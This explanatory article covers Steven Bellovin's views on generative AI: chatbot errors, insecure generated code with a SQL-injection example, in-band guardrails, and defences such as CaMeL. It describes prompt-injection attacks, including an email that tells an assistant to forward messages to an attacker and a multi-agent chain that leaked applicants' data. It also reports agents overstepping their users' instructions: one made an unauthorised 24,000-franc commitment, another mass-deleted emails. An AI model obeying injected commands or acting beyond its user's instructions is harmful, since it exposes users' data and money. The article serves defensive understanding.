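# Steven Bellovin's blog and his views on generative AI

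## Who Steven Bellovin is and where he has written about AI

Steven M. Bellovin is a computer-security researcher and professor emeritus of computer science at Columbia University. He helped create Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups, co-wrote the first book on Internet security, and has held several technology posts in the US government. He has kept a blog, SMBlog, since at least 2007. In recent years he has also commented on generative AI, which produces text, code, images or sound using models trained on many examples. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are built on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

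Bellovin set out his views on generative AI mainly in the talk he gave in April 2024 to mark his retirement from teaching, and in one chapter of a free book on home computer security, which he published in 2026. None of the ten posts in his blog's feed on 4 August 2026 is about generative AI. They run from *Brief Notes on Computer Word and Byte Sizes* (2023) to an obituary from May 2026.

### From Usenet to law

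Bellovin learned to program at 14, in 1965. Columbia had no computer science major when he was an undergraduate there, so he made up his own. *Parting Thoughts*, the slides of his retirement talk, describes two ways of abusing the display terminals on the university's mainframe. One was a fake login screen that captured passwords. The other took advantage of how the terminal sent a line of input. When a user pressed ENTER, the system read whatever lay between a start symbol and an end symbol. If a malicious command sat between another pair of these symbols higher on the screen, the system would read it first. He returns to this kind of confusion between text and commands when he explains why people can trick chatbots.

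Bellovin earned his doctorate at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, in a department that Fred Brooks had founded. Brooks had managed the development of IBM's System/360 mainframes, and Bellovin calls him a tremendous influence. As a graduate student, Bellovin created Usenet with Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis. The three received a lifetime achievement award for this work in 1995, according to his official biography, *Steven M. Bellovin*. The designers knew that nobody would manage the network and that this might cause trouble. They had heard of public-key cryptography, which could have helped authenticate users, but did not know how to engineer a solution with it.

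Bellovin helped introduce TCP/IP, the protocols on which the Internet runs, at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. Configuration errors caused outages on the new network, and he began to wonder what would happen if somebody made such errors on purpose. Around 1986 he started reading the Internet's protocol specifications for design flaws, and he published his first major paper on them in 1989. He and William Cheswick published *Firewalls and Internet Security* in 1994. A firewall filters the traffic between a private network and the outside world. A month after publication, Bellovin told an audience that firewalls did not solve the underlying problem, which was that the software profession did not know how to write secure and correct programs.

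He also spent years in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes Internet protocols. He sat on the panel that chose IPv6, the successor to the original Internet addressing scheme, and shares responsibility for its 128-bit addresses. He led a fight to remove sequence numbers from IPsec, a standard for encrypting Internet traffic, but later concluded that he had been wrong and led the fight to put them back. From 2002 to 2004 he was co-director of the IETF's security area. He considers his major accomplishment there to be the requirement that every new protocol come with a real security analysis.

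Bellovin joined the Columbia faculty in 2005. He later spent a year at the Federal Trade Commission as Chief Technologist and worked part-time at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. Since retiring, he has been a senior affiliate scholar at a technology-law institute at Georgetown University.

By then law had taken up much of his attention, partly for practical reasons. A researcher cannot work on strong cryptography if the law requires a back door in it, and judges and legislators often misunderstand what technology can do. He was also losing interest in pure systems security. In his retirement talk, Bellovin said that "instead of learning ML [machine learning], I learned law." On a later slide he described the last ten years as the time "when I should have been learning ML", and gave this as one reason why he does so little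 modern security work. His judgements about attackers, software defects and control of systems rest on half a century of practice, but he has no comparable record in building or measuring language models.

### What is on the blog

SMBlog carries the subtitle "Pseudo-Random Thoughts on Computers, Society, and Security". It takes no reader comments, because Bellovin does not know how to handle them securely and, as he notes, a security specialist would find a failure especially embarrassing. The ten posts in the feed deal with the following:

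- why computers settled on 8-bit bytes (March 2023)
- his retirement talk, with links to the video and slides (May 2024)
- voting, in three posts: his day as a New Jersey poll worker in 2008, casting a ballot in New York with a fractured shoulder, and a short note on older posts and lever voting machines (November 2024)
- the dismissal of all members of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, among them the Cyber Safety Review Board (January 2025)
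- senior US officials' use of the messaging app Signal to discuss war plans (March 2025)
- a Michigan bill against online pornography (October 2025)
- the publication of his book (May 2026)
- the death of the computer scientist Peter G. Neumann (May 2026)

The closest Bellovin comes to discussing AI in any of these is when he mentions in an aside that he wrote one of the voting posts with dictation software, which "mostly works", and when he remarks that automated content moderation does not work. The notices of the talk and the book are a few lines each and do not mention AI.

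He also did not react on the blog when ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, twelve days after he posted a memoir of Brooks, and his next post was the one on bytes in March 2023. Earlier kinds of machine learning appear in a 2014 post on the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, and a 2019 post on why algorithms can be biased. As of early August 2026, his latest post was the Neumann obituary of 19 May.

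His other outlets add little. The technology site CircleID carries many of his blog posts, but in May 2026 the newest piece on his profile there, CircleID's *Steven Bellovin*, was still the Brooks memoir. Fedi.directory lists an account of his on the social network Mastodon, but a search found no posts on AI from it. His list of publications does include "Degenerative AI?", a one-page 2024 column in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

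### The talk and the book

Bellovin gave the retirement talk on 30 April 2024. Most of its roughly ninety slides are about his career, the state of systems security, and the relation between law and technology. Three are about machine learning, which he calls a comparatively new branch of security, apart from its use in intrusion detection. He asks whether it could analyze or write code, and mentions an informal test of ChatGPT's programming that went badly. He then lists open problems: no one really knows why complex systems produce the output they do, attackers may be able to drive them into odd states, and the models themselves may become targets for theft.

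The slides are notes for a speaker, so they record his questions better than his arguments. They also show some hope alongside his worries. Bellovin complains in the same talk that security has become reactive, with each new defense protecting against fewer and fewer attacks. He names two defenses that might work more broadly, usability and machine learning, "if we can make them work".

Bellovin gives a fuller account in his book *Don't Get Hacked!* (2026), which he wrote for people using their own laptops and phones. It grew out of a talk to the other residents of his building. Version 1.0 is dated 30 April 2026, and Bellovin announced it on his blog a week later in *A New Book* (2026). Version 1.0.9a followed on 13 June. The eight-page Chapter 10 explains how LLMs work, then discusses privacy and AI systems that act for their users. Bellovin states in the preface that he used no AI to write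 the text, though he did use a generative photo editor to remove some signs from one of the pictures.

He opens the AI chapter by warning that "it's possible that this chapter will be obsolete sooner rather than later". He declines to guess whether AI will by then have become safer and more accurate or more dangerous. Elsewhere in the book, by contrast, he aims for timeless advice, avoids recommending products because they change too quickly, and maintains that almost everything in the book was already true 30 years ago. An appendix collects security principles from the other chapters, such as installing updates promptly and encrypting disks, but includes none from the AI chapter.

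AI hardly affects Bellovin's advice on fraud. The slides for *Home Cybersecurity*, a talk he gave to his neighbors on 18 December 2025, do not mention it, and neither do his book's chapters on scams and on security myths. The myths chapter says it is a misconception that the threat landscape changes rapidly. He argues that it is about the same as 25 years ago, since both attackers and defenders have new tools. His main rule against scams is to trust nothing you receive and to call the number printed on your bank card. This works however convincing the message is, so it holds up well against machine-written scams. The scam chapter's omission of AI is therefore less serious than it would be in a book that taught people to spot fraud by its bad spelling.

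### Threat models and attack surfaces

Bellovin uses two terms from the book's first chapter throughout his writing on security. One is "threat model", which states what is to be protected and against whom. He explains it with two photographs of stolen bicycles, which show that whether a lock is good enough depends on the thief and the thief's goal. In the first, the owner had attached a strong lock and cable only to the front wheel. The thief was willing to leave that wheel behind, so he opened its quick-release mechanism and took the rest of the bike, which needed no tools. In the second, the thief wanted the whole bike and cut through a rather weak cable, which takes a bolt cutter or a lot of time.

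Bellovin assumes that home users face ordinary criminals who want money or the use of a computer, for instance to send spam. Intelligence agencies are outside the book's scope. They have far greater technical means and can also use what his mentor Bob Morris called "the three Bs: burglary, bribery, and blackmail".

The attack surface is the set of ways in which an attacker could succeed. His example is an apartment building whose residents worry about burglars. The front door may be open, or a burglar may slip in behind a resident. The garage may offer a way around the door attendant, and the ground-floor windows may have no bars. Whether the upper windows are part of the attack surface depends on the burglar. Thieves used an extensible ladder at the Louvre, and in the 1960s a group lowered themselves from a higher floor to steal gems from the American Museum of Natural History in New York.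 The defender therefore needs a threat model first, and then tries to reduce the number of ways in and guard the rest.

Software works similarly. A word processor full of security holes does little harm to someone who opens only documents they wrote. An email program is much more exposed because anyone can send it something. Antivirus software also has a large attack surface because it examines files from every source and needs special privileges to do so. Bellovin is therefore unsure whether everyone should still run it.

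The blog post on Signal applies the same reasoning to a real case. Bellovin thinks the app's cryptography is almost certainly correct. But the adversaries of people discussing war plans include foreign intelligence agencies, and an ordinary phone on the open Internet is almost certainly not secure against them. Signal also has no central authority to confirm who is in a conversation, and there is no reason for it to display anyone's security clearance. The officials accidentally added a journalist to their group, which Bellovin calls the least of the problems.

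### Failures with more than one cause

Bellovin's clearest recent statement of how he thinks about failure is his obituary of Neumann, who died on 17 May 2026. Bellovin praises Neumann for understanding that problems belong to whole systems, including the people in them, and gives the buffer overflow as an example. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than the stretch can hold, and an attacker may be able to use the excess data to take control.

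When a program runs past the end of an array, one could blame the programmer. Bellovin knew a very good one who, some 40 years ago, wrote a library of text-handling routines before starting on a security-sensitive program, because he did not trust himself to get things right otherwise. One could also blame the programming language C, which many people criticize for allowing such errors, but the C standard leaves the result of these errors undefined, so a compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, is free to add a check. The check slows every access and requires a different way of representing memory addresses, which breaks compatibility with existing operating systems. The fault may instead lie with compilers that optimize too little, or with hardware that does not make checking fast, although the Burroughs B5000 computer had such checks built in as early as 1962.

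Bellovin thinks that programmer, language, compiler, operating system and hardware all interact, and that nobody can remove the complexity by changing just one of them. He had long held this view. He published a column called "Security as a systems property" in 2009, and made the same point about Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exploit features of processor hardware, in a piece that CircleID also published.

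Bellovin uses the same method in the book as in the obituary, which is not about AI. When he asks whether people should trust an AI system to act for them, he considers its unpredictable output together with its weak safeguards and the possibility that someone malicious is giving the instructions.

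## Wrong facts and insecure code

Bellovin's doubts about chatbots begin with how they produce text. He titles the main part of his AI chapter "Spicy Autocomplete?", a phrase he credits to Mike Solomon. Autocomplete is the phone feature that suggests the next few words of a message. He thinks an LLM does the same job, without any understanding, using much more data and far more complex patterns.

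### How prediction works

His example is the phrase "See you later". Suppose something like "Bye!" follows it about 95 percent of the time in the training data. In a small share of cases the next word is "alligator", and then the usual continuation is "After while, crocodile". That reply never appears unless "alligator" came first, so the likely continuation depends on the words before it.

An LLM works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, based on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

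P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose, using invented figures, that "alligator" follows "See you later" 3 percent of the time, and the crocodile line follows "alligator" 90 percent of the time. The probability of the full exchange after "See you later" is then 0.03 × 0.9, or 2.7 percent.

During training, the model predicts each next token in real text and receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.05 for a probability of 95 percent and about 3.5 for one of 3 percent. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to lower the average penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a false statement that many people repeat can receive a lower penalty than a true one that hardly anyone has written down. Bellovin says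 the key insight is that the answers are not necessarily correct, but "resemble what a correct answer might look like".

A model trained to predict text can still learn many facts, because much of the text is true. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, on trivia questions without letting it look anything up. Given some worked examples, it answered 71.2 percent of the TriviaQA questions correctly, but only 29.9 percent of those in Natural Questions, which the researchers suggest leans towards very fine-grained knowledge from Wikipedia. They also found that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones, so readers could not use fluency as a guide to accuracy.

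Bellovin's figures for ChatGPT need some correction. He writes that it uses 175 billion values and that its training data came to more than 45 terabytes. The 175 billion figure is the number of parameters Brown and colleagues report for GPT-3. The 45 terabytes were the compressed text of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, before OpenAI filtered it down to 570 gigabytes. OpenAI combined this with other web pages, books and English Wikipedia, and trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from the mixture.

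Bellovin took the larger figure from the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Data Privacy* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress. The news site MeriTalk quotes the briefing's statement that ChatGPT's model "trained, in part, on over 45 terabytes of text data". Bellovin cites a press article for his figure of about a trillion parameters in GPT-4. OpenAI withheld the model's size in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), so that number remains unconfirmed.

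None of this undermines his explanation of prediction, but the filtering matters for his argument about code, because how common something is online does not alone determine how much it influences a model. OpenAI filtered the web data for GPT-3 and sampled more often from the collections it considered better. As a result, training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web archive.

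### Biographies, police reports and court filings

When ChatGPT first became popular, Bellovin asked it about himself. It consistently got his college, major, graduation date and books wrong. Its answers sounded right, but anyone could have found the correct ones online. He was a hard case for a program that relies on common patterns because he had created his own major. He also points out that software can make such mistakes without generative AI. For example, Google's summary of his education had long contained a wrong entry.

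By 2026 ChatGPT gave him a correct biography, with links to its sources. The links suggest that the system now searched the web before answering instead of relying on its parameters alone. Retrieval had already helped in experiments in 2020. Brown and colleagues report that a system that retrieved documents scored 44.5 percent on Natural Questions, well above GPT-3. Bellovin's test covers one person with an official biography online, and he did not record which versions of ChatGPT he used. It shows that a particular failure went away, but not how often current systems get less well-documented people wrong.

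His other examples come from work where mistakes have consequences. One police department tried using AI to write reports from body-camera footage. *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background of one video, and the report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. Lawyers have filed court papers written with generative AI that cited nonexistent cases and contained made-up quotations. Such output is usually called "hallucination", a word Bellovin has reservations about because it implies agency.

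Bellovin concludes that nobody should rely on such a system without checking its output very carefully, unless they don't care whether it is right. The rule is sound, but its usefulness depends on how much work the checking takes. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a few minutes, and an officer who was present can spot a false claim that someone turned into a frog. Checking a long report with hundreds of claims may take as long as writing it. Bellovin's own use of a generative photo editor was easy to check because he could see whether the signs were gone and the grass looked right.

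### The seminar and the book

Bellovin set a stricter rule for his students. In fall 2023 he taught a seminar on anonymity and privacy with Alex Abdo of the Knight First Amendment Institute. In their opening slides, *COMS E6184, LAW L7777-1—Administrivia*, a page headed "ChatGPT et al." begins "No. Just no." The instructors explain that they are teaching students to think and write, that ChatGPT tends to produce bland, generic answers, and that it makes up citations and quotations without warning.

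The objection about learning would hold even if every answer were correct, because a student who hands in a machine's essay has not practiced writing one. The objection about citations depends on the technology. It mattered especially in this course because mixed teams of law and computer science students were supposed to write papers worth publishing, and the final project made up about 45 percent of the grade. Legal scholarship also demands far more references than computer science does. In his retirement talk, Bellovin recalled having to supply a citation for the range of integers that a 32-bit word can hold. Bellovin and Abdo told students that a citation gives credit, leads to more information and sometimes helps a reader judge whether a statement is credible, and an invented citation does none of these things.

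The policy seems to have been new that autumn. Columbia University's page for Bellovin's security course in spring 2023 has no AI policy and no reading on generative AI, although he added news items to it as late as April.

Bellovin applied much the same standard to himself. He says in the preface that he used no AI to compose the text, and repeats in the AI chapter that the writing is his own, "for better or for worse".

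### Three programs from ChatGPT

Bellovin's argument about code also starts with training data. In the retirement talk, he notes that there are many examples of bad code and few of code known to be secure, and that generative AI can reproduce the bad as easily as the good. When he tried ChatGPT informally, it produced three programs, of which two were buggy and one was insecure. The slide does not include the model version, the tasks or the wording of his requests. The result illustrates his argument but cannot establish a failure rate.

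He jokes that ChatGPT seemed to have learned from "Little Bobby Tables' mom", a character in a well-known web comic. She gave her son a name that contains a database command, and his school lost its student records when it entered the name. This attack is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases. The joke suggests that the insecure program had this flaw, though he does not state this on the slide.

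Consider a Python program that looks up a student's grade by name:

```python
query = "SELECT grade FROM students WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

The program pastes whatever the user types between two quotation marks. If the user types `Alice`, the database receives a sensible request for Alice's grade. But a user can also type `x' OR '1'='1`, and then the database receives this:

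```sql
SELECT grade FROM students WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the user gets everybody's grades. The repaired version sends the command and the name separately:

```python
query = "SELECT grade FROM students WHERE name = ?"
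cursor.execute(query, (name,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder for a value. The database parses the command first and then treats everything the user typed as a name. It looks for a student called `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none. The flaw this prevents is the same kind that allowed the mainframe terminal trick Bellovin remembers from college, in which the system treated text on the screen as a command.

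Both versions return the same grade for Alice, so a programmer who tests only ordinary names will see a program that works. Bellovin's rule is therefore harder to follow for code than for a biography, because whoever checks the code has to think of the attack.

### The 2023 study of 21 programs

A more systematic test from the same period supports him. In *How Secure is Code Generated by ChatGPT?*, Khoury, Avila and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for 21 small programs in five languages. They chose tasks that were each prone to a particular security flaw, and they did not ask for secure code, since a novice might not think to. At first, only 5 of the 21 programs were secure against the relevant attack. The researchers then asked about malicious input or specific weaknesses and requested safer versions, which made 7 more of the programs secure.

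One task was to store a user's input in an SQL database, and ChatGPT's program was open to injection. When the researchers showed it a textbook attack, ChatGPT identified the problem and rewrote the program with prepared statements, the same repair as in the grade example. Other repairs failed. One program joined two pieces of text without checking their length, which allowed a buffer overflow. The new version added a check, but an attacker could defeat it by supplying numbers too large for the computer's integer format.

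ChatGPT was also an unreliable judge of its own code. It said one program was vulnerable to an attack that the code probably resisted. In several conversations it suggested that users avoid entering invalid input, which does not stop an attacker from entering it on purpose. In Bellovin's terms, neither the requests nor the code had a threat model. The researchers got good code when they asked for a password with at least 80 bits of entropy (a measure of how hard it is to guess) from a cryptographically secure random number generator, but a novice is unlikely to know how to ask for that.

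The study also contains evidence against Bellovin's explanation. Two of the tasks called for encryption with popular Python and Java libraries whose default setting is weak. Khoury and colleagues expected ChatGPT to use the default, because most examples online seemed to do so. Instead it chose a safer setting, which the programmer has to specify, so it did not simply reproduce the most common code. For a similar task in C++ it chose the weak setting, and the researchers could not work out why the language made a difference.

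These counts are out of date. The researchers tested a GPT-3.5 model and noted that a much improved version was already available. They had picked tasks likely to go wrong, so 5 out of 21 does not estimate the rate for ordinary programs. But the scoring was lenient, because a program passed if it resisted the intended attack, even if it had other vulnerabilities. Like Bellovin's three programs, the study does not measure how often the models of late 2026 fail.

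### Training beyond imitation

"Spicy autocomplete" describes the first stage of a chatbot's training better than the finished product. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict the next token and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual form of this method, people compare several answers to the same request, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the second model. The chatbot still produces one token at a time, but the probabilities no longer come only from how often things appear in text, so Bellovin's statement that the output matches the probabilities of the training data in the long run does not hold for such a model.

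People may prefer a confident mistake, so their approval is an imperfect substitute for accuracy. Developers can improve accuracy by rewarding a model for results that a computer can check, such as the answer to a math problem or code that passes tests. This weakens Bellovin's argument from training data, because a model can learn from its own successful attempts even where good examples are scarce. But if the tests use only names like Alice, both versions of the grade program earn the same reward. A model gets better at security only if someone includes attacks in the tests.

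AI now also finds software flaws at scale, a use that Bellovin had raised as a possibility in his talk. This use suits his rule about checking, because if a model reports that a certain input crashes a program, an engineer can run the program with that input to see whether it does. False alarms waste time, but they need not mislead anyone. However, attackers can search the same software for flaws.

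### Whether to wait before updating

AI-aided attacks weaken the case for a piece of advice elsewhere in the book. Bellovin tells readers to install updates promptly, but to wait a few days first, because updates have bugs too. Apple once released one that left iPhones unable to make calls. If an update is bad enough, the vendor will quickly withdraw or replace it, and people who waited will avoid the problems that early installers had.

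He also explains that waiting is risky because criminals can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what flaw the update repairs and attack people who have not yet installed it. His delay of a few days is safe only if this takes longer than the vendor needs to notice a bad update. AI can speed up the comparison and the writing of the attack, but users will still take about as long to discover that their phones no longer make calls.

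The advice to wait now looks weakest for browsers, email and messaging programs, which take in material from strangers all day. Bellovin ranks these as the most dangerous software on a home computer and tells readers to update the riskiest programs first. For these programs, it makes more sense to install security fixes at once and keep a recent backup in case one goes wrong. A few days' delay is easier to defend for a program that opens only the user's own files. His separate advice to hold off on major new releases holds up better, because vendors keep fixing the previous version for a year or two.

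### How far these systems can go

Bellovin expects generative AI to improve, but doubts that it will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He describes AGI roughly as a computer system with at least human intelligence that can learn unfamiliar tasks with no more effort than a person would need. He points out that since the mid-1950s researchers have repeatedly promised great things and fallen short, and that funding has dried up in periods known as AI winters. Machine learning began to work very well in the 2010s, but Bellovin thinks today's methods probably cannot reach AGI, and adds that many experts believe generative AI "just can't go very far".

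He also argues that conversation is a poor test of intelligence. Alan Turing proposed that a computer counts as intelligent if a neutral judge cannot tell it from a person in a written exchange. Bellovin thinks that ChatGPT appears to pass this test but is definitely not intelligent, because it lacks generality. Yet GPT-3 already had some generality in 2020. Brown and colleagues gave it tasks such as unscrambling words or using a new word after seeing one definition, and it could often do them from instructions or a few examples, without further training. They left open whether the model was learning something new or recognizing patterns from its training data.

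A new proof is harder to explain as a familiar pattern. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had remained unproven since 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. No earlier text contained a correct proof for the model to copy. Alpöge guided the approach, and success in mathematics does not amount to the general ability that Bellovin has in mind. But the proof counts heavily against the prediction that generative AI cannot go very far.

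The episode fits his rule about checking much better. A text that only resembled a proof would have been worthless. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). People had to confirm that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, but they did not have to trust Claude for any step.

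## Why he distrusts guardrails and AI agents

Bellovin considers agentic AI the main risk that AI poses to ordinary users, apart from the loss of privacy. An agent takes actions for its user, such as sending an email or booking a flight, and may finish before anyone checks them, whereas a reader can check a chatbot's answer before relying on it. Bellovin reasons that people can get around a model's safeguards, that its output is partly random, and that an agent acts on that output.

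### Guardrails and the telephone network

Guardrails are the instructions and training meant to keep a model from doing what its developer forbids. Bellovin got an early version of ChatGPT to answer a request it had refused, and he thinks the weakness lies in the design. Developers write their system instructions in ordinary language. The model reads them before the user's message, but both arrive through the same input, so one can pass for the other. This arrangement is called in-band control.

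Bellovin compares it with the telephone network as it worked until the 1970s. The tones that controlled the network traveled over the same wires as people's voices. Hobbyists known as phone phreaks built devices called blue boxes that produced these tones, which let them make free calls and connect to places that were supposed to be off limits. Today a separate data network controls the phone system, and callers have no access to it.

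Bruce Schneier, a security writer whom Bellovin thanks in his preface, published the comparison first. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) appeared in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* and then, almost two years before Bellovin's book, on Schneier's blog. Schneier recalls that a plastic whistle from a cereal box made the right tone for free calls from pay phones. AT&T could change the tones or make them more complicated, but this stopped only particular tricks. The general fix was a new signaling system that carried commands separately from callers' voices, which became standard in the 1980s.

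Placeholders prevent SQL injection in a similar way, but an LLM has no equivalent. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Schneier concluded in 2024 that nobody could separate an LLM's data from its commands, since the data are supposed to change what it does, but he expected some researcher to find a way eventually.

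Developers can also train a model, so Bellovin goes too far when he writes that they have no other real way to control it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes training that teaches a model to tell privileged instructions from lower-authority text and to resist commands in that text. Users cannot undo this training by typing, because it changes the model's parameters. But the model still has to work out which parts of its input to obey, and it can get this wrong. Slashdot's July 2026 digest, *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*, reports the view that no amount of training will fully solve the problem. Bellovin likewise thinks developers will probably never be able to stop a sufficiently clever user.

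Bellovin's explanation focuses on users who trick a model themselves, but with an agent, the attacker is often someone else. In an indirect prompt injection, a stranger puts a command into an email or web page, and the model obeys it while working for its user. Schneier gives the example of an email with instructions for an AI assistant to forward the three most interesting recent messages to an attacker and then delete them.

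Chatbots and agents have different threat models. A chatbot's guardrails keep its user from getting forbidden output, while an agent's defenses must protect its user from anyone who can send the agent text. An agent that reads email is as exposed to strangers as an email program, and it can also send replies itself.

### Choosing between two answers

Bellovin also points out that generative AI is non-deterministic, so it can give different outputs for the same input. He imagines a system that in effect flips coins to choose between two answers, and over many runs gives one 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent.

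A user who repeats the request five times will probably see both answers. The probability that all five runs agree is:

0.75⁵ + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.237 + 0.001 ≈ 0.24

A single successful test therefore says little about the next run.

Bellovin expects the long-run results to match the training data. Besides later training, a setting called the sampling temperature, T, can upset that match. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

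p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the program squares them to get 0.5625 and 0.0625, then divides each by their sum, 0.625, to get 90 percent and 10 percent. Five runs now all agree about 59 percent of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the program almost always picks the likelier answer. These figures assume that a single token decides between the two answers. In longer texts, the program makes the same adjustment at every token.

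Lowering the temperature makes a system more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If a system chooses between two answers and gives the wrong one 75 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the error rate to 90 percent. Randomness also does not distinguish machines from people as sharply as the book suggests. In his retirement talk, Bellovin said that people are non-deterministic too, and that this is one reason usable security is hard to design.

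Randomness helps a patient attacker. Suppose an injected command works in 1.5 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78 percent. A failure rate that is tolerable for ordinary mistakes may therefore be too high when an attacker can keep trying.

### San Jose and Davos

Bellovin gives an example of a mistake an AI agent could make without an attacker being involved. Someone in New York asks for a flight to San Jose. A human travel agent would ask whether they meant California or Costa Rica, and an airline's website would show both. An AI agent might also ask, or it might assume California because the user usually goes there, even though this trip is a vacation in Central America. It might also pick Costa Rica for someone who wanted California, or choose a San Jose in the Philippines, Arizona or Illinois.

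He also cites a real case from the New York Times, which The Star's *AI agents* (2026) reprints. Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a tiny startup in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. One evening in January he asked an agent to arrange it and went to bed. The agent found and texted people connected with the event, and negotiated with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had secured a place, but it had also gone against Heyneman's instructions by agreeing to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which he could not pay.

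Bellovin doesn't say how the incident ended. The organizers threatened to bar Heyneman, who finally paid nearly €4,000, about $4,600, to attend. The agent's promise could therefore be partly undone, at some cost and embarrassment, but other mistakes are harder to reverse. The Star also reports that an agent started deleting emails by the thousands after Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta's AI lab, asked it to organize her mail. In a test by the evaluation company Vals AI, another agent permanently corrupted a file it was supposed to edit.

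Andrew Lee founded the company behind Tasklet, the tool Heyneman used. He told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user gives conflicting instructions. In the New York Times story, he recommends letting an agent draft any number of emails but requiring it to check with the user before sending one. This would have given Heyneman a chance to stop the offer, but the agent would have had to wait until he woke up, and much of the attraction of an agent is that it works while its user sleeps. Lee says agents can shop, but he advises against using them for that yet.

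### Keeping instructions apart from data

Confirmation steps rely on the user to notice a problem. Another approach limits what hostile text can make an agent do, even if that text misleads the model. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* credits to Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich and collaborators. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025), Schneier wrote that CaMeL seemed like an important advance. Only a year earlier, he had described the separation of data and commands as something for the future.

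CaMeL does not separate them inside a model. It uses two models and ordinary software. Suppose a user wants an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. A planning model sees the request but never the notes. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

```python
notes = find_file("meeting notes")
summary = reader_model("Summarize these notes", notes)
send_email(to=colleague, body=summary)
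```

A second model summarizes the notes, but it cannot send email or use any other tool. A command hidden in the notes may spoil the summary, but it cannot add a line to the program. The software that runs the program also tracks where each piece of data came from and can refuse to email private data to someone who has no right to read it.

The protection is strong, but it can make an agent much less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious commands in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. It reported that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own rival system completed 59. *MetaPermit* (2026) helps explain the difference. In its tests, CaMeL often blocked an attack without finishing the user's task. In 4,706 of 5,581 such cases, the agent stopped with a message after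 at most two tool calls.

An agent that gives up early is secure but of little use. Bellovin's first security principle in the book is that computers are there to be used, and he remarks that leaving one in its box would waste money. The low scores may be partly due to the models, however. CaMeL needs a planning model that can write a correct program before seeing any of the data, and *MetaPermit* tested every defense with the same mid-2026 model, MiniMax-M2.7.

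Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered success rates less for stronger models. On a set of multi-step professional tasks, the average drop was 21.6 percentage points across five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

They also found that the design has a gap when several agents work together. One agent read a database that contained a hidden command and passed the contents to a coordinating agent. The coordinator put a summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as an instruction and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, which is the same solution the telephone companies used.

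In their tests, the average share of successful attacks fell from 12.9 percent without CaMeL to 0.2 percent with it and to zero with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the success rate varied widely by model, from 36.1 percent against GPT-4.1 to 1.5 percent against Claude Fable 5 and zero against GPT-5.5. Later training has thus made some models much harder to fool. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. In large-scale tests, attackers who adapted to their target had some success against every leading model.

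Formal proof can remove some of the remaining doubt. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) identified ways a program could leak secrets despite CaMeL's tracking. For example, an outsider could learn something from a step the program skipped. They built a programming language for agents and proved in Lean that its tracking covers such cases. An agent written in this language resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks. Turning those checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

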